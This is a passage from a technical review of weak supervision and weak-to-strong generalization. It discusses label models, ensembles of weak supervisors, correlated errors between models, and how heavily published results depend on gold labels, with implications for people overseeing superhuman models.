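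Dependence between rules does affect label models when there is enough of it. In their tests with generated keyword rules, Zhang and colleagues also tried the rules most strongly correlated given the true label, and on these data programming, MeTaL and the triplet method clearly beat simpler methods. But this experiment scored only the label models, without training an end model on their output. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which assuming the wrong dependences caused a serious drop in performance. The search system's developers, who assume independence, say minor violations had no significant effect on their final ranking model.

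*Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025) used vision-language models as labeling functions to detect ephemeral gullies, small channels that running water cuts into farmland. The label model did slightly worse than the best single labeling function, but a student trained on its labels beat both by more than 5% in accuracy. The gain evidently came from training the student.

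In WRENCH, a plain vote does about as well as methods that estimate the accuracy of each source, so most of the gain must come from something other than those estimates. This somewhat favors the comparison with weak-to-strong generalization, because results that depended on them would hardly apply to a single supervisor. The vote still needs several rules, however, and works best when they fail on different examples.

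### Several small models and one large student

Several teams have replaced the single weak supervisor with a group. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use such a group to represent people with differing opinions. They fine-tuned five language models of about one billion parameters on 5,000 SciQ questions converted to yes-or-no form. The models' accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%. Each then labeled another 5,000 questions for Qwen-7B, whose strong ceiling was 89.8%.

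They compared three ways of combining the labels. The simplest averages the student's training loss over all the supervisors. Another uses the triplet method to produce one soft label per question. The third, a Bayesian method, trains the student to predict a distribution over possible opinions, treating the supervisors' labels as a small sample from it. The table gives the student's accuracy, averaged over three runs.

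| Supervision | Plain training | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, average of the five students | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| One supervisor, best student | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Five supervisors, averaged loss | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| Five supervisors, triplet method | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 83.1 | 86.6 |

With plain training, five supervisors only match the best single one. That is still useful because nobody would know in advance which supervisor is best. The group also beats the average student by about 2 points. With the confidence loss, the Bayesian version beats the best single supervisor by 2.3 points. The test set has only 1,000 questions, so sampling error alone is about one point.

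The triplet method does no better than plain averaging, as in WRENCH. The supervisors' similarity helps explain why. Cui and colleagues report that any two supervisors agree on roughly 75% of test answers and conclude that they complement each other well, but independent models with these accuracies would agree on only about 59%. At 75% agreement, two supervisors are both wrong on about 16% of questions, twice as many as if their errors were independent. From these agreement rates, the triplet formula estimates that each supervisor is about 85% accurate, when the average is 71%. Because it overestimates their accuracy by similar amounts, the weights stay nearly equal and the result is close to a plain average.

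The gains were also modest in *EnsemW2S* (2025), where an ensemble of weak models supervised Qwen2.5-7B. The student outscored one trained by a single weak model by 2 points on ARC, 3.2 on Quartz and 2.1 on a set of multiple-choice math questions. When the weak models had trained only on easy questions and the test questions were hard, the gains fell to between 1.2 and 2.4 points. The ensemble itself performed about as well as the student, so combining small models had already closed much of the gap that a strong student is supposed to close.

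Adding supervisors can even lower the student's score. Cui and colleagues also tested a task in which the model fills in details such as restaurant names from a spoken request. When all the weak models voted on a single target answer, the student's score fell from 70.3 with three weak models to 67.1 with five, a drop they attribute to one poor model among those added. Averaging the loss over separate answers avoided this problem.

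Other designs try to make the supervisors differ. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) gives a strong student several supervisors that specialize in different domains and tries to identify the right one for each example. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses boosting, which trains weak models in series and makes each one concentrate on the examples its predecessors got wrong. Boosting needs correct labels to identify those examples, and these would not be available for a task that nobody can check.

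The benefit of adding supervisors depends on how correlated their errors are. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) gives the standard result: averaging $K$ teachers with uncorrelated errors of variance $\sigma^2$ leaves a variance of $\sigma^2/K$. If every pair of teachers has an error correlation of $\rho$, the variance is instead

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five teachers remove 40% of the variance instead of 80%, and no number of teachers can remove more than half.

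### How alike models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this similarity directly. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

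$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

The measure is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for perfect agreement, and it uses the models' probabilities, not only their top answers. For plain yes-or-no answers, the formula would give Cui and colleagues' supervisors a score of about (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or 0.39.

Goel and colleagues then repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion and 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy, because a supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student will also disagree with it more. Controlling for the accuracy gap reduces the correlation to −0.35. This is still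 statistically significant, but similarity explains only about 12% of the remaining variation.

They explain the result by complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor has some knowledge the student lacks. To test this, they looked at questions that the supervisor got right and the same student got wrong even after training on gold labels. The student trained on weak labels answered 42.2% of these correctly, which they attribute entirely to knowledge transferred from the supervisor. That seems too strong, since these are yes-or-no questions and random guessing would get about half of them right. A student trained on different labels will also answer some borderline questions differently by chance.

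Similarity between supervisor and student affects judging as well as training. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' written answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. This bias remained after they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

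Supervisors from different companies may not make independent errors. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 openly available models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. On both of the large test sets used, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and harder questions explained little of it. Its cause is unknown, and the models date from early 2025 or before. If the trend continues, adding supervisors from other developers will provide less independent evidence as the supervisors improve.

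### Agreement on a wrong answer

People can share a limit in the same way. Suppose three reviewers judge the 1,000 code changes from the earlier example, where 50 changes have flaws and no person can see 40 of those flaws. The reviewers report whether each change looks sound, and they make independent slips on 5%, 10% and 15% of changes, respectively.

The triplet method estimates that the reviewers are 95%, 90% and 85% accurate. Their true accuracies are about 91%, 87% and 82%, so the estimates look reasonable. Adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind wouldn't reveal a problem, because all the products would be perfectly consistent with one another. The reviewers are independent given how the code looks, so the method measures how well each one reports that appearance.

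Of the 40 changes with invisible flaws, the most careful reviewer alone would approve 38 on average. A majority vote of the three reviewers would approve 39, and a larger panel would approve nearly all of them, because voting removes slips, including the few that led someone to reject a flawed change. A student trained on the votes would receive less noisy labels, but they would still mark most changes with invisible flaws as acceptable. The students in the previous section similarly removed random noise and kept the supervisor's bias.

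Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for numerical predictions. If the true answers shift by any amount and every supervisor's error shifts by the opposite amount, the labels stay the same. Disagreement between supervisors therefore shows how their errors differ but not the error they share.

Their theory also shows that even an accurate description of the supervisors wouldn't be enough to choose between them. The theory covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a ridge regression on frozen features. Such a student reproduces some of a supervisor's errors and filters out the rest, so the best supervisor depends on the student.

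In one of their examples, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and the student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Supervisor 1 predicts $2u + z + v$ and Supervisor 2 predicts $-2u + z - v$. The truth is either $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ or its negative. In the first case, a student trained on Supervisor 1 has a squared error of 4.25, which is worse than the supervisor's 3.25. In the second case, the student's error is 8.25, which is better than the supervisor's 11.25. The unlabeled data, supervisors and students are identical in both cases, so nothing observable distinguishes them. The best mixture of supervisors for training the student is five parts Supervisor 1 to three parts Supervisor 2 in the first case, and the reverse in the second.

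Li and Cai adapt the label-model assumption to this setting by requiring each supervisor's errors to be uncorrelated with what the student learns from every other supervisor. Ordinary independence between the supervisors doesn't guarantee this. With at least three supervisors, agreement then determines everything needed to choose the weights except one common scale, but not whether the student will beat its supervisors. No amount of unlabeled data can supply the missing scale, but a small number of gold labels can. All their experiments are synthetic, and they leave open how often accuracy and usefulness to the student diverge with real supervisors. In these experiments, the rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they had structure.

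## Clean labels for tuning and testing

Agreement between supervisors can't reveal an error they all share, and in Li and Cai's theory only gold labels supply the missing information. Most published results in both settings depend on gold labels for more than the final score. Researchers use them to write rules, train the small supervisor, decide when to stop training and choose which method to publish. People supervising a superhuman model would have no gold labels for the tasks they can't check. A gain is therefore weaker evidence about that case if achieving it required gold labels than if they were used only to measure it.

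### Gold labels behind the rules

Rule authors often begin by reading labeled examples. For *Stronger Than You Think*, researchers read 250 labeled reviews before writing rules that sort Amazon reviews into 31 product categories, and 24 labeled examples before writing rules that find unfair clauses in terms of service. They looked for patterns in each class and turned them into keyword lists and search patterns. Counting how many examples a rule covers, or how often two rules conflict, takes no labels, but measuring accuracy does, and they measured the accuracy of the finished rules against gold labels.

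Those gold labels came from the validation set, labeled examples that researchers keep out of training. They use it to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and to decide when to stop training. They compute the final score on a separate test set. The table gives the sizes for four WRENCH datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples, labeled by rules | Validation examples, gold labels | Validation examples per class, on average | Test examples, gold labels |
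|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | 20,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| AGNews, news topics | 96,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| TREC, types of question | 4,965 | 500 | 83 | 500 |
| YouTube, spam comments | 1,586 | 120 | 60 | 250 |

Zhang and colleagues train their end models without any gold training labels, but the five IMDb rules come with 2,500 gold labels for tuning, and anyone who has those could train on them instead.

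### Tuning without gold labels, or training on them

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested five training methods on eight WRENCH datasets, with RoBERTa as the end model. When they tuned with gold labels, every method beat the rules. When they tuned with the rules' own labels, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with random hyperparameters. Training directly on about 10 gold validation labels per class beat COSINE, a strong method in which the end model also learns from its own predictions, on most classification tasks. COSINE won only with fewer than about five per class. *Stronger Than You Think* responds that the older benchmarks are too easy. It compares a model trained on gold labels alone with one trained on weak labels and then on the same gold labels. On four of six WRENCH datasets, the gold-only model needed fewer than 200 labels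 to match the other model. It needed more than 1,000 on bank customers' questions with 77 classes and on Amazon reviews with 31.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels is about 13 per class for 77 classes and about 32 per class for 31 classes, which is close to the number per class that Zhu and colleagues found. The realistic alternative to labeling a thousand bank questions also takes work, since it means writing 209 rules, and the people who wrote them had 250 labeled examples to read.

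The table shows how much weak labels from a majority vote add at different numbers of gold labels. With more gold labels, the benefit nearly disappears on the chemical and voice-assistant tasks but grows from 0.180 to 0.235 on the contract clauses.

| Task in *Stronger Than You Think* | Gold labels | Weak labels first, then gold | Gold labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair contract clauses, 9 classes (F1) | 50 | 0.345 | 0.165 |
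| Unfair contract clauses | 200 | 0.582 | 0.347 |
| Chemicals and proteins, 10 classes (accuracy) | 100 | 0.625 | 0.504 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 1,607 | 0.820 | 0.816 |
| Requests to a voice assistant, 18 classes (accuracy) | 127 | 0.811 | 0.753 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 2,033 | 0.899 | 0.898 |

Weak labels help most on the contract clauses, where more than 90% of the sentences belong to one class. A random sample of 200 sentences would contain, on average, fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined, but rules can find more among thousands of unlabeled sentences. Flawed code changes are also rare, but a rule can only find flaws that someone knows how to describe.

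The finding that the gain disappears without gold labels comes from tests of five methods on one network. In the IMDb experiment of Lang and colleagues, the student stopped training according to the rule's own labels and still beat the rule. That student can't easily copy a keyword rule, so a badly chosen stopping point does it little harm, but RoBERTa can. Early in training, RoBERTa's predictions matched the true labels better than the weak labels it was learning from, but later they matched the weak labels better. Zhu and colleagues also tried versions of RoBERTa with much less pretraining, which fitted the weak labels sooner and struggled to beat the rules at any point. Pretraining seems to create a period in which the student is more accurate than its labels, and gold labels make it possible to tell when that period ends.

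### Gold labels in the weak-to-strong experiments

Weak-to-strong experiments use gold labels from the first step, when the small model learns the task from correct answers. In the common setup, each language task has up to 20,000 examples, and researchers train the small model, or supervisor, on half of them. A practitioner with 10,000 gold labels would skip the small model and train the large one on them directly, as researchers do to obtain the strong ceiling. Researchers train the small model on gold labels anyway because those labels stand in for whatever taught human raters to judge.

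The small model has an advantage over the human supervisor it stands in for, though, because it learns from correct answers to questions as hard as the ones it will label. A person who rates a superhuman model's code will have to judge work that nobody can check, after learning from code that was simple enough to verify.

The choice of stopping point matters here too. Burns and colleagues tested stopping each training run at its best gold score, which they call cheating. On the language tasks, this added about 15 points of performance gap recovered (PGR) over training to the end and about 10 points over stopping by weak labels, so stopping by weak labels gave only about a third of the available benefit. On reward modeling, stopping at the best gold score added about 5 points. The gains in accuracy are smaller. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 90%, 15 points of PGR is 3 points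 of accuracy. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a little too high.

For large gaps between supervisor and student on the language tasks, gold stopping beat weak stopping by about 15 points under plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss makes the student copy fewer mistakes, so training too long does less harm. In reward modeling, first training on the text of the conversations and then using gold stopping brought PGR to 30–40%. That is a rough estimate of what a good stopping rule could achieve there, if someone found one that worked without gold labels.

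The weak-to-strong results depend less on gold labels for stopping and tuning than much of the earlier literature does. Students in the weak-to-strong experiments generally beat their supervisors without early stopping on gold labels, whereas the rule-trained models in Zhu and colleagues' tests lost nearly all of their gain without tuning on them. One likely reason is that a small model's mistakes are harder to copy than a keyword rule's.

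Weak-to-strong experiments also use clean labels. Burns and colleagues balanced the classes in each language dataset, which requires the true labels, and the threshold in their confidence loss relies on that balance. They also report scoring students against the true labels many times while developing their methods. To guard against overfitting, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. If a method had only suited the tasks and models they tuned on, its advantage should have shrunk on the rest. Chess and reward modeling have one dataset each, so the held-out tasks offer no such check there.

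### Choosing a method

Choosing a method without gold labels is hard because the best one changes from task to task. In the experiments of Lang, Huang and Li, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student, the confidence loss raised accuracy on SciQ from 77.9% to 82.2% but lowered it on BoolQ from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the supervisor's own 64.9%. Someone who chose the loss based on the SciQ result would have had no way to notice the drop without gold labels for BoolQ. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, the same loss raised accuracy on BoolQ from 80.9% to 82.5%.

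The same paper comes closer than most to avoiding gold labels from the target task. Lang, Huang and Li keep four settings of their method and the length of training fixed across all their experiments. The classifier that decides which weak labels to skip is trained on gold labels from a different dataset, and the choice of that dataset has little effect on accuracy. Accuracy on SciQ is 89.8%, 90.6% or 90.7% with three different sources, and on BoolQ it ranges from 83.0% to 83.4%. But the remaining settings come from code that Burns and colleagues published, so the method still depends partly on earlier scoring against gold labels.

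At the other extreme, a search can optimize the gold score directly. In April 2026, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, in which AI agents look for better weak-to-strong methods. They chose the problem partly because it is "outcome-gradable", meaning that PGR on a held-out test set measures how well an attempt worked. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel with a shared forum and an evaluation server. On a chat dataset, a human-tuned baseline reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

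A test set that guides a search becomes a validation set, even if no student trains on it. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the measured score of a method with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If someone tries 100 such methods and the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will be about 3 points too high. When the supervisor and the ceiling are 10 points apart, that adds 0.3 to PGR. The errors are correlated when methods are scored on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, and it probably can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. A method can also work well on one dataset and be useless on others, so it should be tested on different data and models. According to The Decoder's headline, the results vanished in production.

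Even if the 0.97 result held everywhere, it would show that a good method exists and that agents can find it when a server gives them feedback on their performance. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such server.

### Producing a result and measuring it

Some of these uses of gold labels help to produce the student, and others only measure it.

| Use of gold labels | Programmatic weak supervision | Weak-to-strong experiments | People supervising superhuman AI |
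|---|---|---|---|
| Produce: prepare the supervisor | Examples that rule authors read | Training labels for the small model | People's own education and experience |
| Produce: choose hyperparameters and stopping point | Validation set | Mainly the "cheating" analysis | Nothing from the same task |
| Produce: choose the method | Scores on benchmarks | Scores during development | Nothing from the same task |
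| Measure: find the ceiling | End model trained on gold labels | Student trained on gold labels | Nothing |
| Measure: find the final accuracy | Test set | Test set | Nothing |

When nobody can check the answers, there are no clean labels for tuning or testing. A student can still be trained, because plain fine-tuning with settings fixed in advance needs only the raters' labels, but its accuracy can't be measured. If one student nearly always agreed with the raters and another often disagreed, the raters wouldn't know whether the disagreements were corrections or new mistakes. They also couldn't find out whether their substitute for a validation set had worked. Losing the test labels is the more serious problem, because it leaves every choice made in training untested.

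When interpreting the experiments, the order of concern is reversed. Gold labels that help produce a student make it better than its supervisors could have made it, whereas gold labels used only to measure a student don't change it and just let the experimenter see what the supervisors couldn't. The plain fine-tuning results of Burns and colleagues and the IMDb experiment of Lang and colleagues are therefore the cleanest evidence. The best WRENCH scores are weaker evidence because each is the top result of many methods tuned on gold labels.

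### Substitutes for the missing labels

**Easier tasks.** People can usually find examples they judge reliably, and could tune on those. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, the reviewer is right about 960 and wrongly approves 40 with subtle flaws. Suppose the validation set comes from the 960. A student that predicts the reviewer's verdict and a student that recognizes sound code both score 100%, so validation scores can't distinguish them. The gold labels on these examples also match the weak labels, and Zhu and colleagues found that tuning on weak labels was no better than picking settings at random.

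Another of their experiments shows which gold labels are most useful. After training RoBERTa on weak labels, they continued training on a small gold set and varied how many of its labels agreed with the weak ones. Performance was best when around half agreed and fell substantially when more than 70% did. The useful gold labels are the ones that contradict the supervisor, and almost no easy examples have such labels.

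Easier tasks still help with some choices. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter for weak labels on one set of math problems and applied it to a harder set, where 69% of the answers it kept were correct. For question answering, the figure was 98%. A filter can evidently carry over to harder problems, but the lower figure for math suggests that this has limits.

Another option is to use a weaker supervisor instead of an easier task. Burns and colleagues mention "sandwiching", a 2021 proposal in which people without expertise supervise the model and experts check the result. The experts' gold labels then do contradict the supervisors, and the supervisors' mistakes are human ones. This only tests the model on questions that experts can answer.

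Some answers that can't be checked today become known later. If 5 of the 40 flawed changes cause a failure within a year, the reviewer gains five labels that contradict its approvals. The other 35 have caused no trouble yet, but recording them as sound would repeat the reviewer's mistake. The failures therefore give only a minimum for the reviewer's error rate. They also overrepresent flaws that show up quickly, and they provide no information about changes the reviewer rejected, because those never run. Waiting for outcomes doesn't help when the first visible failure would be the harm that supervision was supposed to prevent.

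Burns and colleagues list properties that a well-trained student should have and that people might measure directly, without labels. Its answers should be consistent with one another, it should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, and bringing out the right behavior shouldn't require large changes to the model. If two answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong. But a student that reliably predicts a rater's opinion could also be consistent, and Burns and colleagues leave open whether a student's error can be estimated without labels.

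**A few expert labels.** The remaining option is to pay for a small number of very careful labels and combine them with many weak ones. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, analyze a procedure with two steps. A large network first learns features by predicting $m$ weak labels. A simpler model then learns the real task from those features, using only $n$ gold labels. They ask how quickly the excess error, meaning the error above that of the best model of this kind, falls as $n$ grows:

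$$\text{excess error} \propto \frac{1}{n^{\gamma}}$$

With $n$ gold labels alone, excess error commonly shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Robinson and colleagues prove that adding $m$ weak labels can improve this to $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, if the error on the weak task shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $m$ grows with the square of $n$. Cutting the excess error to a tenth then takes about 10 times as many gold labels instead of 100 times, along with 100 times as many weak labels.

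They tested this on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, using a network with 90% accuracy as the weak labeler. $\gamma$ rose from 0.46 with gold labels alone to 0.97 with weak labels added. Cutting error tenfold takes about 150 times as many gold labels at the lower rate and about 11 times as many at the higher one. When the weak labels had random errors instead, $\gamma$ rose from 0.45 to 0.81, so systematic errors were no more harmful than random ones here. In other experiments, the student copied its supervisor's biases. The results probably differ because here the weak labels only shape the features, while the gold labels determine the final predictions. Burns and colleagues similarly found that a classifier trained on gold labels did better when the network had first been trained on weak ones.

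The theorem assumes that if two sets of features lead to the same prediction of the weak label, they serve equally well for the real task. This is plausible when the weak labeler is right 90% of the time about cats and trucks, but it fails for code with flaws that reviewers can't see. One set of features might record the flaw and another might not, and both could predict the reviewer's approval perfectly. Training on approvals does not favor the first set, so the gold labels would have to teach the network what the flaw looks like. A network that already represents such flaws from its earlier training might need only a few gold labels, but whoever wrote them would still have to know which changes are flawed.
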